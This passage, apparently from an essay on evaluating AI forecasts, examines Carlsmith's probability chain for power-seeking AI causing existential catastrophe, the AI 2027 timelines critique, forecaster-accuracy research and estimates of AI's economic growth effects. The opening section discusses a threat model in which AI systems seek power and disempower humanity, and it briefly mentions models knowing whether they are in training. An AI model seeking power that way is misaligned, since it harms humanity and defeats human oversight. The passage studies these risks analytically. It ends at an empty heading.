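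Forecasts of catastrophe have fewer measurable inputs. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Final answer if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power is useful for | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
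| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways than to build a version that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
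| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith's argument is valid, but he says that its premises are too imprecise for a prediction market and that his numbers are unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using low and high values for every premise gave a range from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

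In a chain like this, small changes in the probability of each premise produce a large change in the final estimate. Six premises at 80% each give 0.8^6, or 26%, while six at 90% give 53%. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten points raises his estimate from 5% to 12%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to under 2%. Two people who disagree mildly about each premise can therefore reach estimates that differ by more than a factor of six.

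Judging by the last column of the table, someone who thinks the risk is much higher than Carlsmith's estimate has to argue for a higher probability on the third or fifth premise. Raising the sixth would barely change the total. If a reader considers the first two premises settled as true, Carlsmith's other numbers imply a risk of about 10%.

That calculation keeps the later probabilities the same, but they should probably change too. One reason Carlsmith put only 40% on the third premise was that fifty years is a long time to make progress on the problem. If powerful systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had much less time, and 40% may be too low.

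Researchers can tie some of the premises to evidence by making them narrower. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a list of related claims. One of these, which he doesn't list as a premise, is that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are still in training. Researchers can test that claim on existing models, but they can't test in the same way whether power-seeking would go as far as disempowering everyone. The 40% for the fifth premise is therefore still a judgement about how people and governments would respond. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and governments and companies to react to them, so a run of serious incidents that nobody managed to correct would be evidence for his argument, and prompt, lasting corrections would be evidence against it.

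### Does splitting a claim make it look unlikely?

The usual objection to arguments that multiply the probabilities of several stages is that they can make almost anything look improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, and 0.5^6 is about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chances at 75%.

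The main mistake was in the conditional probabilities. Each stage Trump passed was evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances at the next one should have risen. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with 90% probability, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each with 40%. His chance at the first stage is then 45%. Someone who uses 45% for all six gets 0.45^6, or 0.8%. The correct figure is

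0.1 × 0.9^6 + 0.9 × 0.4^6 ≈ 5.7%

which is about seven times as high. After four successes there is a 74% chance that he is the strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 64%, when the person using 45% throughout would say 20%.

Arbital lists other mistakes. People forget that there may be more than one route to the outcome. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, which was Silver's last stage. People also dislike giving probabilities as high as 95%, so every extra stage lowers the final estimate, and a sceptic has a reason to add stages. The page quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who concludes that nobody should use the method.

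That conclusion is too strong. The chance that several things all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities, so any error must be in the numbers or in the list of stages. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can misuse the method, but defended using it with care. A commenter in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* argued that stages are fine in principle, but that most people can't properly condition each of some thirty events on all the earlier ones. That seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer six premises to thirty.

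Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. He wrote that his estimate was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and that he would have added a percentage point or two for this. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak evidence that splitting the argument into six premises did no harm, since he already knew the answer and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. A better test would be to give the two versions to different groups who had seen neither. His more convincing reply is that an argument with one or two premises can make it hard to see how many things have to go wrong, so its author may overestimate the risk.

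*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that people can also push a probability up by listing many ways for something to happen. Suppose someone lists ten routes to a catastrophe and gives each a 7% chance. Adding them up gives 70%, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.93^10, or 52%. If all ten depend on the same underlying failure, it could be as low as 7%. People rarely do the sum and instead say there are many ways for AI to go wrong, leaving the reader to imagine a large total, which is harder to check than Carlsmith's table.

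### The critique of the AI 2027 timelines model

An audit can be much more thorough when forecasters publish their calculations. The AI 2027 team released the code behind its dates along with the story, and in June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized that code in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

The code estimated when AI would be able to do the job of an AI company's programmers, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods started from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a person would need. This length was about 15 minutes in early 2025, and the authors assumed that it would first double in 4.5 months. In one version of the forecast, which they gave a 45% weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

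titotal worked out what this implies. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

This never exceeds T/a, however large n is. Here T/a is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite task length before the end of 2029, even if it starts at a billionth of a second. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting length of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave a median date of 2035.

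The formula also shows that some of the authors' apparent disagreements mattered little. Lifland thought that AI would have to handle tasks that take ten working years, while a co-author thought six weeks would be enough. Ten years is about 80 times as long, but on this curve AI gets there only eight months later. The 10% mattered far more, since the limit would be 90 months at 5% and 30 months at 15%. The authors gave most of their inputs a range of values, but they fixed this one and the starting length.

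titotal found other problems by comparing the write-up with the code. One section fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research, but the simulation never used the result and took the forecasters' own guesses instead. Running the model backwards implied that AI research was going about 66% faster than in 2022, though one of the authors had guessed that AI tools were adding only 3% to 30%. One of the arguments for accelerating progress was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it really was, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

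The part of the critique most useful for judging other forecasts compares two curves. titotal fitted the authors' accelerating curve and a different one to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable parts and fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other only a few months. The fit to past data therefore gave hardly any reason to prefer the authors' curve, and they needed a separate argument for its shape.

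The forecasters answered at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each, and blamed the poor fit to the past largely on a bug. Fixing that bug made the median date about nine months later. In the simpler method with Lifland's inputs, all the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

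They kept the accelerating curve and now thought they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They add that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year task should find a two-thousand-year one only slightly harder. These are reasons to expect acceleration at some point, but they don't show that it had begun by 2025 or that each doubling should take 10% less time.

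The two sides also disagree about how good a model has to be before anyone should publish it or rely on it. titotal thinks people shouldn't base major decisions on a model with so little support. The forecasters reply that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is already betting on how soon AI will change the job. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but says titotal sometimes demands too close a match to past data.

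The forecasters are right that refusing to model the future doesn't make anyone's guesses better. But several of the most important inputs were their own judgement expressed as numbers, and many readers took the graphs as evidence beyond that judgement. Kwa makes a similar point in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* about the group's later model, which is still highly sensitive to how sharply progress accelerates, and there is little data on that.

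Publishing the code made these corrections possible, but someone still had to do the checking. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had already run the simulation and distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but who still missed many of the problems titotal found. titotal also made a mistake, accusing the forecasters of leaving an input out of their write-up when it was in one of the tables, and corrected this after publication.

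If AI does reach the milestone in 2027, the original dates will look fairly accurate, but because of the bug, readers in 2025 had less reason to believe them than the graphs suggested.

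## Whether better reasoning goes with better forecasts

An audit can expose a bad argument, but it doesn't show how far to trust a forecaster whose argument seems sound. People who reason carefully tend to forecast better, but the link is fairly weak. Researchers have been testing it since the 1980s, mostly with questions about world politics.

### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s Tetlock began asking 284 experts on politics and economics to predict events. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that each expert saw three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and divided ten points among them according to how likely they seemed. The project ran for almost twenty years because Tetlock had to wait to see what happened.

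Tetlock published the results in his 2005 book "Expert Political Judgment". The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules and sometimes even chance, according to the summary in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015). Some did better than others, and their style of thinking seemed to matter. Tetlock used the term "hedgehogs" for people who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes" for people who combine many smaller ideas. The foxes were less overconfident. He also found that experts whom the media often consulted were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

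A fox's argument isn't necessarily more rigorous than a hedgehog's. A hedgehog who derives everything from one principle, such as that the more intelligent side always wins or that new technologies always spread slowly, can state the premises very clearly. A fox who weighs eight considerations may be unable to say exactly how they led to a forecast of 30%. So the way of thinking that forecast better in Tetlock's research is often hard to check.

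### Training people to reason better

Foxes and hedgehogs may differ in more than how they reason, so experiments give better evidence that reasoning itself matters. The largest came from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a series of forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team randomly assigned volunteers to a short course or no training. The course took less than an hour and taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates, use statistical models where they exist and watch for common biases.

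Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones. If an untrained person scored 0.20, a trained one would score about 0.18 or 0.19. That is a good improvement for an hour's training, and because forecasters were assigned to the course at random, the course probably caused the improvement. But it combined many pieces of advice, and the researchers couldn't tell which of them helped.

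### What good forecasters write

The forecasters in these tournaments also wrote short explanations of their forecasts. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to look for features of the text that were associated with accuracy.

One feature was the use of a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. One question from 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a medium- or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last such launch had been in 2017, which gives a reader some basis for estimating the probability. The researchers also distinguished rationales that weigh opposing views ("however") from those that add reasons for the same conclusion ("moreover").

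The first sample contained 27,507 rationales by 485 people hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.18 with using reference classes and 0.20 with weighing opposing views, but only 0.11 with adding reasons on one side, about the same as with word count (0.12). The second sample contained 69,263 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, and the correlations were higher, at 0.32 for reference classes and 0.28 for opposing views.

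These are modest numbers. Suppose a reader picks two forecasters at random and bets that the one who uses reference classes more is also the more accurate. If both qualities follow a bell curve and their correlation is r, the reader wins with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

That is about 56% of the time for a correlation of 0.18 and 60% for 0.32. The higher figure probably overstates how much a reader can learn about a person from the text, because the second sample mixed untrained people working alone with trained teams and superforecasters. Training and teamwork improved accuracy and led people to use more reference classes.

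Length explains some of the link but not most of it. In the first sample, people who wrote more also used more reference classes, with a correlation of at least 0.7. Adjusting for length lowers the 0.18 to about 0.14.

Forecasters' own accounts of their methods were less informative about their accuracy. In the last year of the project, they could tick a box to say they had considered a reference class. Ticking it correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for what the software found in the text. A commentator who only says they "looked at the base rates" should therefore get less credit than one who states them.

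In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) compared the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters among 2,284 people on a public forecasting site. The best wrote about 50% more than the worst. They used less emotional language, quoted outside sources more often and referred more to the past. Their writing was also harder to read. Using only the text, a program identified a forecaster's group correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

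The researchers then gave the program only the first rationale each person had written. Of the 100 people it ranked highest, 67 were in the better half. When people were ranked by the accuracy of their first forecast instead, 62 of the top 100 were in the better half, and the difference could easily be luck. So a paragraph of reasoning was about as informative as one settled forecast, which makes it useful when a forecaster has no record, but still weak evidence.

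Cautious wording is a somewhat unreliable sign of accuracy. Zong and colleagues found that the better forecasters on the site expressed more uncertainty. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between tentative words and accuracy in their first sample, but only 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, in their second. Zong and colleagues also compared each of 19 financial analysts' best and worst forecasts of company earnings, and found fewer expressions of uncertainty in the accurate ones. Good forecasters may hedge more in general but know when they don't need to.

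None of this measures whether an argument is valid or its premises are true. The software counted words and patterns, so a rationale with an irrelevant reference class could still score well. The rationales were also short, averaging 73 words in the first sample. Schwarz and colleagues report that some forecasters spent longer preparing a talk about a question than they would spend on a typical question in a tournament with large prizes. Good reasoning might matter more when people have time to do it.

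All these texts date from before 2020, when people generally had to write such texts themselves. Anyone can now ask a language model to add a base rate and a counterargument to a forecast they have already made, which probably makes both features less informative.

### Judging people by their process or their results

Judging forecasts by the argument or by the record is like judging employees by how they work or by their results. Psychologists call these process accountability and outcome accountability. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock found that having to answer to others can make people more careful, but can also have no effect or do harm. Many researchers came to prefer process accountability, partly because pressure for results seemed to make people cling to failing decisions. But Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability and adaptive performance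 under uncertainty* that most of the experiments lasted one session and used tasks with known answers.

The researchers ran a longer test, a ten-month tournament with 1,850 forecasters. All the forecasters took the same training and were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The researchers judged the first group only on accuracy, the second only on process, and the third equally on both. Half of the process score came from signs of effort, such as how often forecasters updated their forecasts and how many links they gave. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of how useful the written reasons were and how well they applied the training.

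The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on a scale from 0 to 2. The scores, halved to match the usual Brier score, were 0.139 for the group judged on accuracy, 0.149 for the mixed group and 0.165 for the group judged on process. The gap between the accuracy and process groups was 0.23 standard deviations, and it grew over the season.

The gap was much smaller for individuals, about 0.009. The squared error of a group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. The process group may therefore have lost accuracy mainly because its members made similar mistakes while trying to follow the same guidelines.

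Process accountability produced explanations that persuaded and helped more readers. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the process group's comments, compared with 8.2% for the group judged on accuracy. These changes improved the readers' forecasts 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the comment. But the process group's greater persuasiveness wasn't a sign that its members forecast better. The mixed group's comments persuaded readers 9.9% of the time, and its members' individual scores were as good as those of the group judged on accuracy.

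Karvetski and colleagues' figures for the same season show that rewarding explanations can make them longer without improving the forecasts. Trained people working alone wrote an average of 62 words when the researchers judged them only on process, and 46 when they got no process score. Their standardised accuracy was almost the same, at 0.00 and 0.01 respectively.

The experiment only roughly matches the choice facing a reader of AI forecasts. The process score rewarded effort and helpfulness, not logical validity, so someone who checks premises and arithmetic might do better than those raters at spotting good forecasters. The group judged on accuracy also received new scores about three times a month, so its members could learn from their mistakes, which someone forecasting the economy of 2040 can't do. Many questions about AI also involve both a lot of chance and political controversy.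 *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't help on tasks with either, and sometimes made performance worse.

### Complexity and persuasion

Readers can easily mistake difficulty for rigour. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) describes an experiment in which 200 people with postgraduate degrees read the abstracts of two published papers, one of which had an added sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. Overall, readers judged the abstract with the meaningless equation to be of higher quality. Tetlock's experiments with imagined scenarios showed that vivid detail can also persuade without being accurate.

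People can buy a complicated model without understanding it. Armstrong interviewed analysts at a large firm that had bought an expensive model of how advertising affected its market share. The seller had run courses on it, but none of the analysts could explain how it worked.

Green and Armstrong collected 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods from 32 papers to see whether complexity improves accuracy. In 81 of them, the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. Green and Armstrong count a method as simple if the people using the forecast can understand how it works, however many variables it has. The AI 2027 simulation would probably count as complex, since even someone who had run it missed many of its faults.

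The 27% is a rough figure. Green and Armstrong call their estimates crude, and they favour simple methods and decided for themselves which methods were simple. Counting ties as successes for simplicity also makes the record look more one-sided. The evidence has also changed since then. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) describes a contest to forecast shop sales that attracted many more machine-learning methods than earlier contests and let them learn from large sets of related sales figures. The best machine-learning entries beat the simple methods, but only 7.5% of teams beat one very simple benchmark.

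Complicated models can forecast better than simple ones when they have plenty of data to learn from. Forecasters of AI's effects on society rarely have that much data, so a complicated model should have to beat an extension of the past trend before we rely on it. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk failed to beat that baseline.

### Breaking a question into parts

Splitting a question into parts makes the reasoning easier to check, but it improves accuracy only under certain conditions. Green and Armstrong recommend it when there is reliable information about each part, when different causes affect the parts, and when each part is easier to predict than the whole. In their main example, a study of traffic accidents, modelling urban roads separately from other roads gave more accurate forecasts in 76% to 85% of 63 comparisons, depending on the measure of accuracy.

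Adding estimates is also safer than multiplying them. If a forecaster overestimates two quantities by 20% each, their sum will be 20% too high, but their product will be 44% too high.

Cotra's model of AI timelines partly meets these conditions, since there were past figures for chip prices and spending but not for the computation needed. Carlsmith's argument about catastrophe hardly meets them, because none of its six probabilities has a long series of past results. The traffic study therefore gives no reason to think his 5% estimate is more accurate than a direct guess.

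It also helps to estimate where things stand now separately from how fast they are changing. Green and Armstrong cite two studies in which this seemed to reduce errors substantially. This split would have helped in AI Digest's survey, where the starting figure for revenue was out of date.

### From missile tests to AI

The 2019 tournament had 399 questions, which stayed open for an average of 97 days. Seventy per cent were about politics and international relations, and only fifteen questions were about technology. Karvetski and colleagues give two examples of the technology questions, a radiation accident and a telecoms merger. The findings probably apply best to AI questions of the same kind as the tournament's, such as whether a government will pass a particular law by the spring or how much revenue a company will report next quarter. Chang and colleagues suggest that their results on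 accountability are most relevant to forecasts one to two years ahead.

The use of reference classes may be a weaker sign of accuracy in longer-range forecasts. Forecasters could easily agree on what counted as an earlier North Korean missile launch, but they don't agree on what counts as an earlier case of transformative AI. Someone can choose a class that supports what they already believe and still write the kind of rationale that the software scored highly.

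The tournaments also rewarded accuracy and had clear rules for settling each question, while commentators in public debate often want to persuade and can leave their predictions vague. Karvetski and colleagues recommended testing their measures on media commentary for this reason. Until someone shows that the measures work there, a commentator's use of past cases and opposing views is a reason to read the argument closely, but only slight evidence that the forecast is right.

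## Using base rates, with growth and jobs as the test case

Past cases give the reader a number to start from, even when they reveal little about the forecaster who cites them. The reader chooses a reference class of similar past cases, counts how often the outcome occurred in it (the base rate), and then adjusts for what is different this time.

Suppose employers might halve the number of payroll clerks within ten years, and we want to estimate the probability. Imagine records of 200 occupations over five decades, which makes 1,000 cases, with employment halving in 30 of them, a base rate of 3%. In most of those cases, no machine could do the occupation's main task. Among the 40 cases where one could, employment halved in 10, or 25%. This narrower class fits payroll clerks better, but it has so few cases that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 13% to 41%. About 20% would be a reasonable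 starting estimate.

Forecasters should adjust a base rate using only facts they didn't use to choose the reference class. A forecaster who chose the narrower class because software can do payroll shouldn't raise the estimate again for the same reason. They could lower it if the law required a person to approve every payment.

### An event that has never happened

Counting is harder when the outcome has never occurred. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule adds two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, so after s successes in n trials the chance of success on the next one is

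(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Historians of AI usually date the field from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. In the 70 years since, nobody has built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that someone builds it in the next year is therefore 1/72, or about 1.4%. After n years without success, the chance over the next m years is m/(n + m + 1), so the chance over the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

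These numbers depend heavily on when the counting starts. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, considers several defensible start dates. Counting from each to 2026 gives the following results.

| Start of the count | Years without success | Chance next year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 (philosophers try to represent reasoning with symbols) | 376 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
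| 1945 (first digital computer) | 81 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 1956 (Dartmouth conference) | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 2000 (computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable) | 26 | 3.6% | 27% |

The start date matters so much because Laplace's rule counts only past failures as a reason for doubt. In 1956 the rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Ambitious research projects tend to take decades, which would have justified a much lower starting estimate.

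Davidson's solution is to choose the first year's probability using other reference classes. If it is 1/N, and the forecaster keeps one imaginary success, the chance after n years of failure is

1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice for N was 300, which now gives a probability of 1/370, or 0.27%, for the next year. Starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises this only to 1/326, or 0.31%, because a forecaster who expected a long wait learns little from a few more decades of failure.

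The figure of 300 came mainly from ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Davidson listed 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, and then lowered the estimate because the list left out failures. Davidson considered well-known mathematical conjectures, which each had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year, less relevant. Davidson called all these arguments weak and thought anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 was reasonable.

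Davidson also tried counting research effort instead of years. If each fixed percentage increase in computing power counts as one attempt, a decade of rapid spending contains many attempts, and the chance of success by 2036 rises from 4% to 15%. Davidson then averaged several versions, giving some weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence is impossible, and got an 8% chance by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

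Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI already was, so the 8% is only a starting point. Suppose a reader thinks the progress since 2021 was ten times as likely in a world where artificial general intelligence arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The odds then rise from 8:92 to 80:92, a probability of about 47%. That factor of ten is a judgement about AI, and it changes the answer far more than moving the start date from 1956 to 1945.

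### Another electricity, or another industrial revolution?

Economists who expect modest effects usually compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his list of inventions from that period, which includes the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. None of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate, even though desktop computers have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

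If we count nine such inventions and no acceleration, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 11 chance that the next one will raise the growth rate. That is probably too high, since the rule again starts from 50%. But the inventions may have mattered more than the steady 2% suggests, because growth might have slowed without them.

People who expect AI to break the growth trend compare it with the industrial revolution, after which the world economy grew about ten times as fast. Two such breaks in 10,000 years, farming and the industrial revolution, give a rate of 1 in 5,000 per year. Davidson also assumed two transformations, but spread the chance over history in proportion to technological progress, most of which is recent. That gave an upper limit of about 1 in 130 for a modern year, nearly forty times as high.

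Which comparison is better depends on what AI will be able to do, so counting can't settle it. Electricity made workers more productive, but it didn't let factory owners create more workers. It is a good comparison if AI only helps people do their jobs, but a poor one if AI can do the jobs itself and firms can make as many copies as they can afford to run.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known estimate of a small economic effect from AI. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving.

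The calculation starts with the share of tasks exposed to AI, which Acemoglu took to be 19.9%. Only 23% of those would be profitable to automate within ten years, so AI would affect 4.6% of the economy. In two experiments with language models, the saving in labour averaged 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%:

19.9% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

That is the gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Some sources give 0.71%, because the draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (April 2024) assumed a slightly larger saving. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to under 0.53%. He argued that the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and that later tasks would more often depend on context and have no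 clear measure of success.

The 23% is the weakest of these inputs because it came from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to build a separate system for each task. But a firm can use the same language model for many tasks. If every exposed task were profitable to automate, the gain would be 2.9% over the decade.

Others have used similar methods and got larger estimates. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) updated the inputs with newer studies and projected a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate.

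But no reasonable change to the inputs of Acemoglu's estimate leads to explosive growth. Even if exposure were twice as high, every exposed task were profitable and the saving were twice as large, productivity would rise by only about 1.1 points a year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that his paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones, including faster scientific discovery. Acemoglu didn't expect that to matter much within ten years. His assumption is reasonable if AI remains an assistant, but it excludes the scenario that people who expect explosive growth have in mind.

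### The argument for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Their main argument is that AI could stop the number of human workers from limiting growth. Income from output could be spent on more AI workers, who would produce more output and also do research that makes everyone more productive.

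In their model, growth keeps accelerating if

β + λ/φ > 1

β measures how much output rises when people invest in more of everything they can produce. λ/φ measures how much extra research raises productivity, allowing for the fact that new ideas get harder to find, and their estimate for the United States is 0.32. Today firms can build more machines but not more people, so β is roughly capital's share of income, about 0.4. The sum is 0.72, and growth doesn't explode. If firms can build workers as well, β rises to about 1, the sum is 1.32, and doubling the inputs eventually multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5.

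A second version of the argument relies only on cheap AI workers, not on research. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing needed to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker. At that price, growth would pass 30% a year if people saved at least a fifth of their income, as people in many countries do. The result is sensitive to the price, because at $60,000 per worker they would have to save over half.

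Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century. Their estimate covers both events, but some economists have since reported it as the chance of explosive growth if AI can replace most labour. For example, someone who gives such AI a 70% chance and the whole sequence a 50% chance must think explosive growth is about 71% likely once the AI exists.

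Acemoglu's estimate is therefore compatible with much of their reasoning. The two sides disagree about whether AI will be able to replace people in nearly all tasks, including research, or whether some essential tasks will still need people.

Jones and Tonetti show why even a few remaining tasks could matter so much. They call such tasks weak links. If a factory can make car bodies for nothing but still has to make engines by hand, it won't produce many more cars. Suppose AI could do tasks that account for a share s of the economy in unlimited quantities at no cost. Output would then be multiplied by

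(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2%. Mental work that someone could do remotely might be a third of the economy. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, automating all of it would raise output by about 19%. The answer depends very much on σ, since at 0.75 output would more than triple.

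They also simulate what happens as automation spreads. If machines improve at the rate they have in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast simulation starts with income per person growing by 4.2% a year, so it doesn't describe the recent American economy.

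Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) finds that the two camps differ mainly over weak links. A reader can therefore ask anyone who forecasts explosive growth which tasks will still need people, and when AI will take them over. Someone who forecasts 2% growth should explain why AI will remain unable to do those tasks.

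### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

The researchers described three levels of AI ability that the world might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The researchers then asked how fast the US economy would grow, both overall and in the rapid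 scenario. These are the median forecasts of yearly growth in the late 2040s.

| Group | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (companies and policy) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's study summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, notes that a difference of one percentage point in growth compounds, so the economy of 2050 would be 25% larger in the rapid case than in the economists' overall forecast. The economists' reasons for not expecting more growth included the decades it took to benefit from electricity, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. They were very unsure about the rapid case, where their typical 80% range for growth ran from 1% to 7%.

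Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among economists about long-run outcomes was over what such powerful AI would do to the economy once it existed, rather than whether it was coming. Disagreement was also greater within the groups than between them.

Faster AI progress may therefore change economists' growth forecasts less than AI researchers expect. If economists give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect 3.5% growth in that case, an overall forecast of 2.5% implies growth of about 2.3% in the other scenarios. (Medians don't combine exactly like this, but it is close enough.) Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% then raises the forecast only to 2.9%. For someone who expects 20% growth in the rapid case, the same change would raise the forecast from about 5% to 11%.

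The 14% is probably out of date, because the survey closed in February 2026, before the acceleration that led some forecasters to bring their dates for automated AI research forward to 2027. Only two of the economists who took part came from the group the researchers had chosen as especially well known, and participants were younger and less cited than those invited. But adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the results.

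### The case for slow diffusion

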